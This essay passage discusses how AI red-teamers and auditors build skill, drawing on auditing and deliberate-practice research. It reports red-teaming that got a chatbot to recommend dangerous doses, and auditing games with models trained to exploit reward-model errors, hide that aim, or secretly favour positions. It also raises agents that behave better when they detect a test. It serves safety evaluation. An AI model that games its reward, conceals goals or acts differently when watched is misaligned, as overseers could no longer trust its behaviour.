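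Bringing in an expert doesn't always solve the problem. An interviewee in *Organization Matters* worked on an AI therapy product with advice from psychologists, who knew their subject but not how generative AI works. Users were often confused or dissatisfied when the AI gave them standard psychological questionnaires, so the team had to shorten the questionnaires. As with the security engineer at DEF CON, the work required knowledge of both the subject and how the system behaves.

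### What red-teamers find out, and what they don't

When an attack works, the red-teamer sees the result at once. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the red-teamer still doesn't know how often the same prompt would work, why it worked, which other prompts would do the same, or whether the answer counts as harmful. Repeating the prompt can show how often it works. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team sent it each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

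Testers usually get no signal when they miss a fault. Suppose a company asks Hannah, a tester with a background in computer security, to spend a week testing its pharmacy chatbot.

On Monday a red-teamer tries two approaches she learned from colleagues. By lunch, one has gotten the chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose. The other fails eight times in a row, and she drops it. On Tuesday she tries the first approach 40 times and succeeds 12 times.

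On Wednesday Hannah asks ordinary questions about combining medicines. One answer is fluent and polite but leaves out a serious interaction between two drugs. She isn't a pharmacist, so she marks the answer as fine. On Thursday she has three conversations in Turkish. The chatbot gives dangerous advice in about one in ten Turkish conversations, but these three go well and she moves on. On Friday she reports the dosage problem, and the developers thank her and fix it.

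Hannah has learned something true about the approach that worked, but her conclusion about the other one is much less certain. The first succeeded in 30% of Tuesday's attempts. Eight independent failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%, so the approach she dropped may be just as good. She will probably never find out, because she no longer uses it.

She also believes that the chatbot is safe in Turkish, but three conversations would miss a fault that appears in one conversation in ten 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). She would have needed 29 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. More attempts would not have helped on Wednesday, because she would have misread each bad answer in the same way. Her Friday would have been the same if the answer about the two drugs had been correct.

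The following week she will probably start with the approach that worked. Her attack success rate may rise, and her confidence with it, even if she finds fewer kinds of fault. Over a few years she could become very good at a small part of the job without noticing how narrow her skill is.

Her manager could correct some of this. A pharmacist could recheck a random sample of the answers Hannah passed, including those she had no doubts about. A second tester could work on the same chatbot without seeing her notes, and the two could then compare findings. Each would learn to look for faults that only the other had reported, though faults that both missed would stay hidden.

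Red-teamers can also learn from repeated testing. Microsoft's team put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair. A fault found in the second round may be one the red-teamers missed in the first, or it may be new, since Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that repairs can introduce new risks. Running the same test on the old version would help show which it is, and would give red-teamers some of the feedback about misses that they normally lack.

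### What practitioners say is missing

Even the feedback on successful attacks is less clear than it looks, because practitioners lack shared standards for success. Participants in a study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues described answers that began with a refusal but then gave harmful information. Others were unsure how to count instructions that sounded dangerous but were wrong or fictional. Two struggled to decide whether song lyrics amounted to a copyright violation, and one removed 100 copyright-related prompts from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with their labels. Two beginners could therefore learn opposite lessons from the same attempt, depending on who scored it.

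Most practitioners also get little help from outside their own discipline. One dataset builder said that judging instructions for making poison gas takes a professional, and that people in the humanities and social sciences would be more sensitive to certain ideas than computer scientists. But none of the 22 had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming. In *Organization Matters*, few red-teamers had used research on actual users to decide which harms to look for. When asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers, such as teenagers or people who easily believe others.

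Red-teamers have little time, partly because their work starts so late. Eleven interviewees in *Organization Matters* said red-teaming began after the software had been built, and four mentioned testing just before release. At that stage a serious finding can delay the product. One red-teamer's boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the team should let the defenders win. When another team showed that it could get into a weather-prediction system and pause its sensors, furious leaders ordered the team to stop. Red-teamers learn from this kind of feedback which findings are unwelcome.

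Hours on the job aren't always useful practice. One interviewee wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand forbidden terms. Such work may be necessary, but it probably teaches little after the first few hundred, and it is far from the targeted exercises that deliberate practice calls for. Junior staff may also have few experienced people to learn from. On one government project, the red team had six junior members, while the defending side had seventeen senior engineers.

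Red-teamers outside the large companies can lose access to the systems they practise on. OpenAI cut off one dataset builder's laboratory because its research, which involved producing and evaluating harmful content, broke OpenAI's terms of use.

### The psychological cost of practice

Red-teamers may spend hours reading about violence, abuse or suicide, and they often have to help produce the material. To test whether a model will produce racist propaganda, for example, a red-teamer may have to write as a racist would. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that helping to produce such material makes red-teaming different from content moderation, where people review what others have posted.

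Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not fully protect red-teamers from distress. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner whenever she answered wrongly. The participants knew that she wasn't real, but they still showed physical signs of stress. The reaction was weaker but still present when they communicated with her only by text. Pendse and colleagues also cite earlier reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red-teamers. They argue from existing research and did not measure how common these problems are.

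Direct evidence comes from small groups. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or test content and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. Participants described failures of workplace support and barriers to career growth. In earlier research, some content moderators felt that being able to do the work meant something was wrong with them, and Pendse and colleagues say that Zhang and colleagues found similar experiences among red-teamers. Getting better at the job can itself distress people who feel this way.

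As red-teamers become more skilled, they may also be exposed to more harmful content. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that a successful operation depends on finding and reviewing increasingly harmful content. It lists possible safeguards, including warnings, breaks, mood monitoring, and letting red-teamers opt out or choose topics they can tolerate.

Red-teaming does not distress everyone. Participants in an early exercise at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, generally enjoyed the work, and one reviewer called the tasks "so fun". According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the organisers told participants to stay within their own risk tolerance and suggested alternating with less harmful tasks. They also paid for time instead of setting quotas, which can add to the stress. These conditions may partly explain why the participants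 fared better than other red-teamers, but so may the choice of participants or the material they saw.

*Organization Matters* describes much worse conditions. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support, and one red-teamer said staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health. At one company, men who were uncomfortable testing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left. Managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. When red-teamers leave, the team loses what they had learned.

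This limits how much a red-teamer can practise. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 content moderators in which more frequent exposure to distressing material went with more distress. That is a correlation from a related occupation, and it doesn't show how many hours are safe for red-teamers. A cautious manager would still keep sessions on the worst material short and let people stop without giving a reason. Beginners could do much of their practice on less disturbing faults, such as a shop's chatbot promising refunds the shop doesn't give. They would learn to vary their attempts, keep records and estimate how often a failure occurs, though someone would have to test whether those habits carry over to harmful material.

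## How auditors learn their work

Auditors usually get even less feedback than red-teamers. They reach a conclusion, often that a developer's claim is true, and may never find out whether they were right. Almost no published research looks at how AI auditors learn, so most of the evidence below is about financial auditors.

### What an auditor has to learn

Suppose a company says its coding agent always asks permission before deleting a file. It gives the auditor 500 test runs as evidence, and the agent asked in every one.

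The auditor needs evidence that the company didn't select, such as logs from real use or test runs the company left out. Much of the skill is knowing what to request, since an auditor who doesn't know a log exists won't ask for it.

The auditor then forms hypotheses about how the claim could be false. The agent might behave better when it can tell it is in a test. Or it might ask when a user tells it to delete a file, but not when it runs a script that deletes files along the way. If the first hypothesis is right, logs from real use should show the agent failing to ask before all sorts of deletions. If the second is right, it should fail to ask mainly when running scripts, both in tests and in real use. An experienced auditor looks for results that distinguish between the two hypotheses, while a beginner may simply collect another 500 runs of the same kind.

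The company's own evidence is still useful because, if the runs were independent, 500 successes in a row make a failure rate above about 0.6% unlikely, though only for the kind of deletion the company tested. The auditor also has to ask what the evidence would look like if the claim were false. A company that repaired every failure in its test set before handing the set over would have 500 perfect runs whether or not the claim was true.

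At some point the auditor has to stop. Say that one in five comparable agents has a serious fault of this kind, and that a careful search finds the fault 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After one clean search, the chance that the agent is faulty is

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%.

A second clean search lowers the chance that a fault is present to about 4%, and a third to under 2%, provided that each search could catch what the others missed. Repeating the same search lowers it much less. Whether 4% is low enough depends on how bad the fault would be. In practice, auditors have to estimate both the 20% starting chance of a fault and the 60% chance that a search would find it, and doing this sensibly may be the hardest part of the job to learn. Often they stop because they run out of time, as did the three investigators who had six days inside OpenAI.

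### Why auditors seldom find out that they were wrong

Suppose the same auditor examines ten such systems a year, of which two have the fault, and she misses 0.8 of these two on average. If one missed fault in ten eventually comes to light and somebody connects it with her audit, she will hear about a wrong clean report roughly once every twelve and a half years. About one in eleven of her clean reports is wrong, but she hears of an error in only one in 110, so she could reasonably believe that 99% of them are right.

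The numbers are invented, but missed faults can easily stay hidden. The developer may replace the model within months, and the fault may disappear with it. People harmed by the fault may not know a model was involved. A fault that does surface may take years to do so, and by then the auditor has probably forgotten why she thought the evidence was good enough.

Auditors hear about false alarms quickly, because a developer who thinks a finding is wrong will say so within days. An auditor who learns mainly from these complaints will become less ready to call a system faulty. This changes her response bias but may not improve her sensitivity, which is her ability to tell faulty systems from sound ones. The pressure is presumably stronger when the developer also chooses and pays her.

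### What research on financial auditors found

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts comply with accounting rules. They too can clear a company and not learn for years that they shouldn't have. Researchers have avoided this delay by giving auditors exercises that have a defensible answer.

*The Effect of Experience on the Auditor's Organization and Amount of Knowledge* (1992) notes that studies had not regularly found a positive relationship between auditors' experience and their performance. Early researchers had often assumed that experience was what made an auditor good. One explanation the paper considers is that experience helps indirectly, and only if the auditor acquires the relevant knowledge from it.

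In *Determinants of Auditor Expertise*, Bonner and Lewis (1990) compared auditors' performance on several audit tasks. They tested how well a simple measure of general audit experience explained the differences between auditors, and how well measures of knowledge and ability that psychologists considered important for auditing did. More experienced auditors did better on average, but knowledge and what Bonner and Lewis call innate ability explained the differences better than experience did.

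The comparison was between different auditors, so it didn't follow anyone as they learned. A test of working adults also can't establish that an ability is innate. Knowledge and ability are hard to separate, because able people may learn more from the same work. *The Effects of Instruction and Experience on the Acquisition of Auditing Knowledge* (Bonner and Walker, 1994) builds on a model in which instruction, experience and ability determine how much knowledge a person acquires, and knowledge and ability determine performance. In this model, ability helps auditors perform better both directly and by helping them acquire knowledge.

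Years of service can be a poor guide to an auditor's expertise because they don't show what the person spent them doing. *Experience Effects in Auditing* (Bonner, 1990) points to the role of task-specific knowledge. Two auditors with ten years each may have had very different amounts of practice at a given task. Task difficulty could matter too. *A Model of the Effects of Audit Task Complexity* (Bonner, 1994) reviewed earlier research on two tasks, ratio analysis and judging whether a company can stay in business, to see how complexity affected performance. If a task is so easy that novices do it well, or so hard that veterans fail too, a study will find no benefit of experience even where the veterans know more.

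### How financial auditors can be trained

Much of the training research uses ratio analysis. The auditor predicts a financial ratio, such as profit as a share of sales, and compares it with the ratio in the accounts. If the two differ, the auditor has to work out which error could have caused the difference. Invented sales, for instance, would change the ratios differently from a missing payment. This is similar to the coding-agent example, in which each hypothesis predicted a different pattern in the logs.

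*An efficient method for acquiring auditing procedural knowledge* reports that earlier research found auditors need practice and certain kinds of feedback to gain procedural knowledge. The study tested worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out. Their effect depended on what facts and rules the learners already knew, so the same course may not suit everyone on a team.

*Knowledge Acquisition in Auditing* (2001) reports an experiment in which novice auditors learned to judge real-estate valuations. It tested two cheap, informal training methods, explanatory feedback, which told learners why a judgment was right or wrong, and self-explanation, in which learners worked out for themselves why a valuation had been judged reasonable. Both methods helped, and combining them helped more than using either alone.

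Self-explanation is especially attractive for AI audits because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Before seeing a colleague's conclusion, a trainee can write down why a developer's claim seems true and what would have changed her mind. But she still needs feedback, or she may only get better at defending her mistakes. The experiment also tested novices on one kind of valuation, so it is weak evidence about whether self-explanation can make a competent auditor excellent.

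On-the-job experience can also organise auditors' knowledge in an unhelpful way. Nelson, Libby and Bonner (1995) compared grouping accounting errors by transaction cycle (the part of the business concerned, such as sales or payroll) with grouping them by audit objective (such as checking that a recorded sale really took place). Auditors estimated the overall frequency of errors equally well under both groupings, but the results imply that knowledge organised one way can be harder to use in an audit organised another way. AI auditors could have the same trouble if they learned about failures by type of harm and then had to work through a developer's safety policy clause by clause.

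One possible remedy is to teach the categories of error first. Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1997) examined how knowing the categories before gaining experience affects how accurately auditors learn how common each one is. The order plausibly matters in evaluating AI too, since a trainee who has never heard of a kind of failure would struggle to track how often it occurs.

Some evidence suggests that auditors' skills can transfer between industries. A dissertation, *The effect of experience on the development of knowledge structures*, had auditors of financial firms judge whether companies might fail. These auditors knew how to review loans, which similarly involves judging whether a borrower will survive. On two manufacturing firms, their accuracy did not differ statistically from that of auditors who specialised in manufacturing. They were also significantly faster on the four evaluations in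 the study. Two firms is a small test, and finding no difference doesn't prove that the groups were equally good. Still, the result is a reason to look at what two tasks have in common, and not only at whether they belong to the same industry.

Other knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to put it into words. *The Role of Tacit Knowledge in Auditor Expertise and Human Capital Development* (Bol, Estep and colleagues, 2018) revisited a 1997 model in which firms value tacit knowledge in experienced auditors but not in inexperienced ones. A firm that fits this model would have little reason to look for tacit knowledge in its juniors or to reward them for acquiring it early.

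### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for someone hiring AI auditors is to ask which tasks a candidate has practised, and with what feedback, before asking about years of experience. The training experiments also give reason to explain answers to trainees as well as mark them. Both lessons are inferences from financial auditing, though neither depends on anything specific to accounts.

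Other features of financial auditing carry over less well to AI. Vera-Muñoz, Kinney and Bonner (2001) describe the financial audit as a relatively constant and structured task. The knowledge it requires is well defined, auditors gain it through formal training and experience, and accounting firms' standards and decision aids help them see each problem in the right way. An AI auditor may examine a medical chatbot in March and an autonomous coding agent in June, with no settled list of what to check in either. A junior accountant can also work beside someone with thirty years in the profession, while large language models are too new for anyone to have that much experience auditing them.

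An accountant's training is more useful for some AI audits than for others. Checking whether a company followed its own written safety procedures consists largely of reading documents, interviewing staff and testing internal controls, which accountants already do. Their training won't help much in finding out whether a model has a hidden tendency to deceive its users.

### Auditing games

Auditing games let people practise answering this second kind of question. One group trains a model to have a particular fault and keeps the fault secret. Another group investigates the model and reports what they think is wrong. Because the first group planted the fault, they can tell the investigators within minutes how well they did.

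The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use to steer a model's training. They first trained it on invented documents about supposed biases in reward models. One was a bias toward chocolate in recipes, so the language model would add chocolate where it didn't belong. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to avoid admitting its aim. It also began to exploit biases left out of this second stage, which suggested that it had learned a general objective and not just a set of habits.

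Four teams then had up to three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. None knew the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious material and tried prompts designed to make the model reveal more than it normally would. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into pieces that people can try to interpret.

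The four teams had different access, so this result is a poor basis for ranking them by skill. A team that can read the training data may find documents that come close to describing the fault, while a team restricted to prompts has to infer it from behaviour. The result doesn't prove that access was decisive either. If one of the four teams was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. Tools, familiarity with them and luck could all have contributed. Because people worked in teams, the result also can't show which members found the fault.

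A successor, *AuditBench* (2026), provides many more targets. It consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring a country or opposing AI regulation. Asking a model directly doesn't reveal its behaviour. The auditors were AI agents, so the results can't show how well humans would do. Some tools that performed well when tested alone did little to help the agents. Human trainees could have the same problem, and would need practice in deciding when to use a tool and how to interpret its output.

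Auditing games are good practice material. They cover the whole job, from collecting evidence to committing to a conclusion, and trainees get feedback in days rather than years. A trainer can also see where a trainee went wrong. The trainee may never have considered the right hypothesis, or may have considered it and dropped it too early, and these mistakes need different exercises.

These games are less good as tests as they are now run. Players who know that a model contains a fault will keep looking until they find one, but a working auditor has to decide whether there is anything to find. A trainer could correct this by mixing in models without a planted fault and not saying how many, so that trainees sometimes have to defend a report that finds no fault.

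A trainee can also be tested on each secret only once. Anyone who has read about the chocolate will recognise that model quickly, and a trainee who has seen one version of a hidden behaviour will find the others more easily. A careful trainer would use some behaviours for practice and save quite different ones for the test, to see whether the improvement transfers. Even then, planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, and nobody knows by how much.

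### Courses and certificates

Few people will qualify as auditors through auditing games in the near future. Training companies already sell lead auditor courses for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. These courses generally take a few days and end with an exam. In 2025, ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors, introduced an AI audit certificate for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. Candidates have to pass a multiple-choice exam.

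Such exams test knowledge, not just attendance. Research on financial auditors gives some reason to think that knowledge matters, provided it is knowledge of the task. But a candidate who knows that an auditor should look for evidence the developer didn't select can still fail to notice in a real audit that all the evidence came from the developer. To find out whether a certificate predicts performance, an employer would have to give holders and non-holders the same audit exercise and compare the results.

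### Competence in the Illinois and California laws

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The law, SB 315, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audits are annual and that the requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

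Illinois law requires auditors to be competent but defines competence loosely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of the AI models it covers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the enacted law in the same terms. The requirement therefore applies to the firm, which can meet at least part of it by showing whom it has hired. The audit provision requires no exam or trial audit, and the developer hires the auditor.

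The Senate's text is more exact about independence. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the report must describe the method and list the people involved. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require auditors to read material on its premises. These restrictions have good security reasons, but they will make learning harder, because auditors who can't keep their notes can't go back to them when a fault is discovered later.

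The Illinois audit is also mainly about compliance. The report describes whether the developer has complied with the law's provisions on safety frameworks, which are the developer's written procedures for managing catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). An auditor could do this competently and still be poor at finding a hidden fault in a model.

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed AB 1405, which sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

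To register, an auditor must list any relevant certifications but doesn't have to hold one. The auditor must also describe its procedures and the basis for any claims it makes about their accuracy, reliability or validity. This is the closest the law comes to requiring information about performance. A firm could support its claims with results from exercises with planted faults, but it could also make no such claims and have nothing to justify. The registry must state that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

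The firm must also ensure that the people on an audit "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge, skills and abilities, so it initially judges its own staff's competence. Accountants licensed in California can satisfy the rules on independence and competence by following their own profession's standards. This is sensible for checking internal controls but doesn't ensure that they can investigate a model. As in Illinois, the independence rules are more specific than the competence rules. For example, a firm may not audit its own work or assign someone who held a responsible job in the audited area of the company within the past 12 months.

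Two other provisions could help auditors learn, although that isn't their purpose. Reports must describe material gaps in the evidence, which forces auditors to ask what they haven't seen. Auditors must also keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years. If a system later turns out to be faulty, someone can reopen the file and find out whether the auditor lacked the evidence or misread it.

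According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce objected at a hearing on the bill that there were no objective standards for judging the quality of AI auditors, and warned that a registry without them would create distrust. A supporter replied that the bill was a good first step. The Chamber represents businesses that may have to pay for audits, but its concern about missing standards was reasonable. Under the law, auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

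A companion law, SB 813, may supply some. It covers organisations that verify whether AI systems comply with state law, and CIO Dive reports that the governor signed it at the same time. A July analysis of an earlier version, written for the California State Assembly, describes a commission that would publish standards for assessing AI systems and criteria for deciding which auditors are qualified. Those criteria could include a performance test, such as an auditing game with the same access rules and time limit for every candidate.

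## What deliberate-practice theory says about training evaluators

Red-teamers and auditors learn mostly by doing the job, and they seldom hear about the faults they miss. Psychologists have studied how people improve under better conditions, mainly in music, chess and sport. None of the studies below tested AI evaluators, so the conclusions about them here are inferences.

### Practice, experience and repetition

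In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) argued that differences in performance, even among the best performers, are closely related to how much deliberate practice people have done. Deliberate practice means activities designed specifically to improve performance. Talent was the usual explanation for outstanding performance, but they gave inherited characteristics only a small role, such as in how active a person generally is.

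Part of their evidence came from violinists of different standards, who estimated how many hours a week they had practised in each year of their musical lives. According to the summary in *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014), the best violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice by the age of 20, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600.

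The estimates may be reasonably accurate for recent years. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, report that the musicians' estimates of their weekly practice correlated at 0.74 with diaries they kept for a week. Memories of practice at age eight are probably less accurate. The direction of causation is also unclear. Macnamara et al. quote the psychologist Robert Sternberg's objection that people stop doing what they do badly, in which case hours of practice are partly a sign of ability.

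Ericsson and colleagues also collected older evidence that people with long experience can still perform well below their best. In one study, typesetters with about ten years of experience improved their performance by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks after their employer offered a bonus for better work. If evaluators are at all similar, a grader who has marked answers for years may still have plenty of room to improve.

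Ordinary work offers few chances to practise any particular skill. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may get 5 to 15 pitches, of which one or two test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the same batter can face several hundred. A grader who tends to overlook missing drug warnings has a similar problem. If 2% of answers lack a necessary warning, she has to read about 600 answers to see 12 such cases, and nobody will tell her which answers they were.

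People at work also have good reason to stick to methods they trust, because mistakes are expensive. In a later handbook chapter, Ericsson wrote that doing routine work proficiently may bring no further improvement, and that getting better depends on deliberately trying to change some aspect of performance. Ericsson and Harwell describe expert pianists aged 52 to 68 who had averaged 57,739 hours of solitary practice but played no better than young experts who had averaged 17,927. Ericsson and Harwell think much of the extra practice maintained skills the older pianists already had. Ageing may also have cancelled some of the benefit.

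Repetition is not enough either. Ericsson and colleagues say that even highly motivated people improve very little without adequate feedback. People can also repeat a poor method indefinitely. In an experiment on remembering strings of digits, one participant who kept rehearsing the digits hardly improved, while all those who linked them to things they already knew improved dramatically. Another participant, who found an efficient way to retrieve the digits, improved by over 1,000%. A trainer who looks only at an evaluator's score would miss a poor method, so the trainer should also watch how the evaluator works.

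### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson and Harwell set out four criteria:

1. A well-qualified teacher assesses the individual trainee and decides what that person should improve next.
2. The trainee understands the goal well enough to keep it in mind, as a violinist can imagine the sound of a passage before being able to produce it.
3. The teacher prescribes an exercise that gives immediate feedback on each attempt.
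4. The trainee makes repeated attempts, correcting each one in light of the last.

Ericsson and Harwell distinguish deliberate practice from three other activities that people call practice. Naïve practice is simply doing the activity, such as playing a match or doing a job. Structured practice follows a plan that isn't tailored to the individual, as when a coach trains a whole team. In purposeful practice, people work on their own weaknesses but without regular guidance from a teacher.

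A week of ordinary red-teaming would be naïve practice, and a workshop where twenty graders work through the same examples would be structured practice. A red-teamer is doing purposeful practice if she notices she is poor at long conversations and spends an hour a day on them, using a model with a known weakness.

Deliberate practice in the strict sense may not yet exist for AI evaluators. Teachers of AI evaluation have a few years of experience and little evidence about which exercises work, while music teachers can draw on centuries of knowledge. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, cite a claim, from a paper Ericsson co-wrote, that Scrabble players cannot engage in deliberate practice because the game has no professional coaches. Most AI evaluators also lack professional coaches.

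The lack of an experienced teacher may not be a serious obstacle. When Ericsson and Harwell reanalysed earlier studies, the correlation with performance was 0.56 for deliberate practice and 0.51 for purposeful practice, a difference that could easily be chance. With only eight results of one kind and six of the other, they could have missed a real advantage for deliberate practice. Still, an organisation has little reason to delay training until it finds an experienced teacher.

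### When people can learn to judge

Practice can improve judgment only if there is something to learn from. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when that is the case. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments are often wrong, and Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were remarkably good, but they found that they agreed about most things.

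Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. The researchers then created a course to teach those signs to new nurses. The same method might help an AI team whose best evaluator finds faults but can't explain how.

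According to Kahneman and Klein, intuition becomes reliable when the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and people have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice and feedback. Infection in infants meets the first condition because it produces early signs. Long-term political forecasting appears not to meet it. In a study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

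The first condition allows for some uncertainty. Good poker players lose many hands, but the cards follow regular odds, and players get better at finding favourable bets with practice. Likewise, a red-teamer can learn which approaches tend to work even though a language model answers the same prompt differently each time.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from their environment. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and his predictions came true. Similarly, an evaluator could become more confident in her mistakes if her team trained an automatic grader on her verdicts and then used it to check her work, because the grader would tend to reproduce those mistakes.

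Confidence is a poor guide to skill. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure. Evaluators therefore need to compare their confidence with results.

Kahneman and Klein also think most professionals are expert in only some parts of their job. Financial auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse with signs of fraud. A team should therefore consider each evaluation task separately.

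The table below applies both theories to five such tasks. The entries are predictions, which only training experiments can test.

| Task | Speed and truth of feedback | Stability of cues | Expected benefit of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting generated text | Immediate and true in an exercise, where the organiser knows the source; rare in ordinary work | Low, because new models may write differently | Possibly large for the models used in training, but short-lived |
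| Finding factual errors | Fast and true where a reliable reference exists | High for methods of checking; low for the look of a wrong answer | Large for checking within a subject; smaller for judging by feel |
| Eliciting failures | Immediate and usually true when an attack works; absent for faults nobody finds | Moderate, until the developer changes the model | Large at first, then narrow unless the targets vary |
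| Rating severity | Fast if a panel has already rated the case, but true only by the panel's standard | High if the standard is written down and stays the same | Better consistency; less certain gains in accuracy |
| Judging hidden motives | Within days and true in auditing games; slow or absent for real systems | Unknown, because planted motives may leave different traces from real ones | Moderate for methods of investigation; doubtful for intuition |

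Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, so training can still help with a task that has poor cues if the evaluator can check the answer in some other way. A false date in a fluent biography may look exactly like a true one. Practice won't teach a grader to see the difference, but it can teach them to look up every date and to choose better sources.

Evaluators who become more consistent at rating severity may also become more accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Their only advantage was that they applied the same weights every time. Practice that makes severity ratings more consistent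 could help in the same way, provided evaluators already weigh roughly the right things.

### How much practice explains

Ericsson and colleagues claimed that differences in practice can largely explain differences in performance. Macnamara et al. tested this claim by combining 157 correlations between how much people had practised and how well they performed, taken from 88 studies with 11,135 participants in total.

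The average correlation was 0.35. Squaring it gives the variance explained, so about 12% of the differences between people were statistically associated with practice. The same three researchers published a *Corrigendum* (2018), and Hambrick and colleagues have since given slightly different figures.

| Field | Results | Variance explained, 2014 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 26% | 24% |
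| Music | 28 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | under 1% | 1% |
| All | 157 | 12% | 14% |

The link between practice and performance is stronger than these percentages suggest. If both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 means that the more practised of two randomly chosen people performs better about 61% of the time. The figure is 67% for games, where the correlation is 0.51, but only 52% for professions, which is barely above chance.

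The evidence is thin for the professions figure, which looks discouraging for anyone who trains evaluators. The figure comes from seven results, with 321 people in total, in computer programming, flying military aircraft, refereeing soccer and selling insurance. The correlation was 0.05, and its reported p-value implies a 95% range from roughly −0.15 to 0.25. Practice could therefore explain between 0% and about 6% of the variance in these studies.

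The referees are the closest of the four to evaluators, because they judge what they see. But Ericsson and Harwell point out that the researchers who studied the referees said most of their practice hours had little to do with making accurate calls, so counting those hours can't show whether practice at making calls would help.

Macnamara et al. also sorted the activities by predictability, which depended on how much a situation can change while a person plans and acts, and on how many actions are possible. Practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency.

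On this measure, grading a finished answer is fairly predictable because the answer doesn't change while the grader reads it. Red-teaming a chatbot is less predictable because each reply changes what the red-teamer should do next. However, this predictability differs from the regularity that Kahneman and Klein require. An unchanging answer may contain no sign that it is false, so graders can't count on benefiting from practice as much as runners do.

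The results also depended on how researchers measured practice. Practice explained 20% of the variance in performance when they interviewed people about their past practice, 12% when they used questionnaires, and 5% when people or computers logged practice as it happened. Macnamara et al. think logs are more accurate, which would mean that studies based on memory exaggerate the relationship. People who perform well may, for example, assume they practised a lot.

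### The objection and the reply

Ericsson (2016) objected that Macnamara and her colleagues had added up hours of any type of practice, whereas the original research looked for the conditions under which people learn best. Three years later, Ericsson and Harwell argued that most of the 88 studies had not measured individualised practice. Some counted hours of study or attendance at lectures. One study of athletes included hours spent watching their sport on television. The international athletes in that study had spent eight times as many hours being coached individually as the state-level athletes, who had watched nearly twice as much of their sport on television. Adding such hours together hides the difference between individual coaching and other activities, which is the difference that matters most to the theory.

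Ericsson and Harwell therefore kept a result only if the study measured reproducibly superior performance, the practice was aimed at improving that performance, and people practised alone or with individual supervision. Only 14 results qualified: five from games, five from sports, three from music, one from a spelling competition and none from the professions.

In these 14 results, the average correlation was 0.54, which explains 29% of the variance. Ericsson and Harwell then corrected for measurement error, because poor measurement makes a correlation look weaker than it is. They assumed a reliability of 0.6 for the practice estimates and 0.8 for the measures of performance, where 1 would mean no random error:

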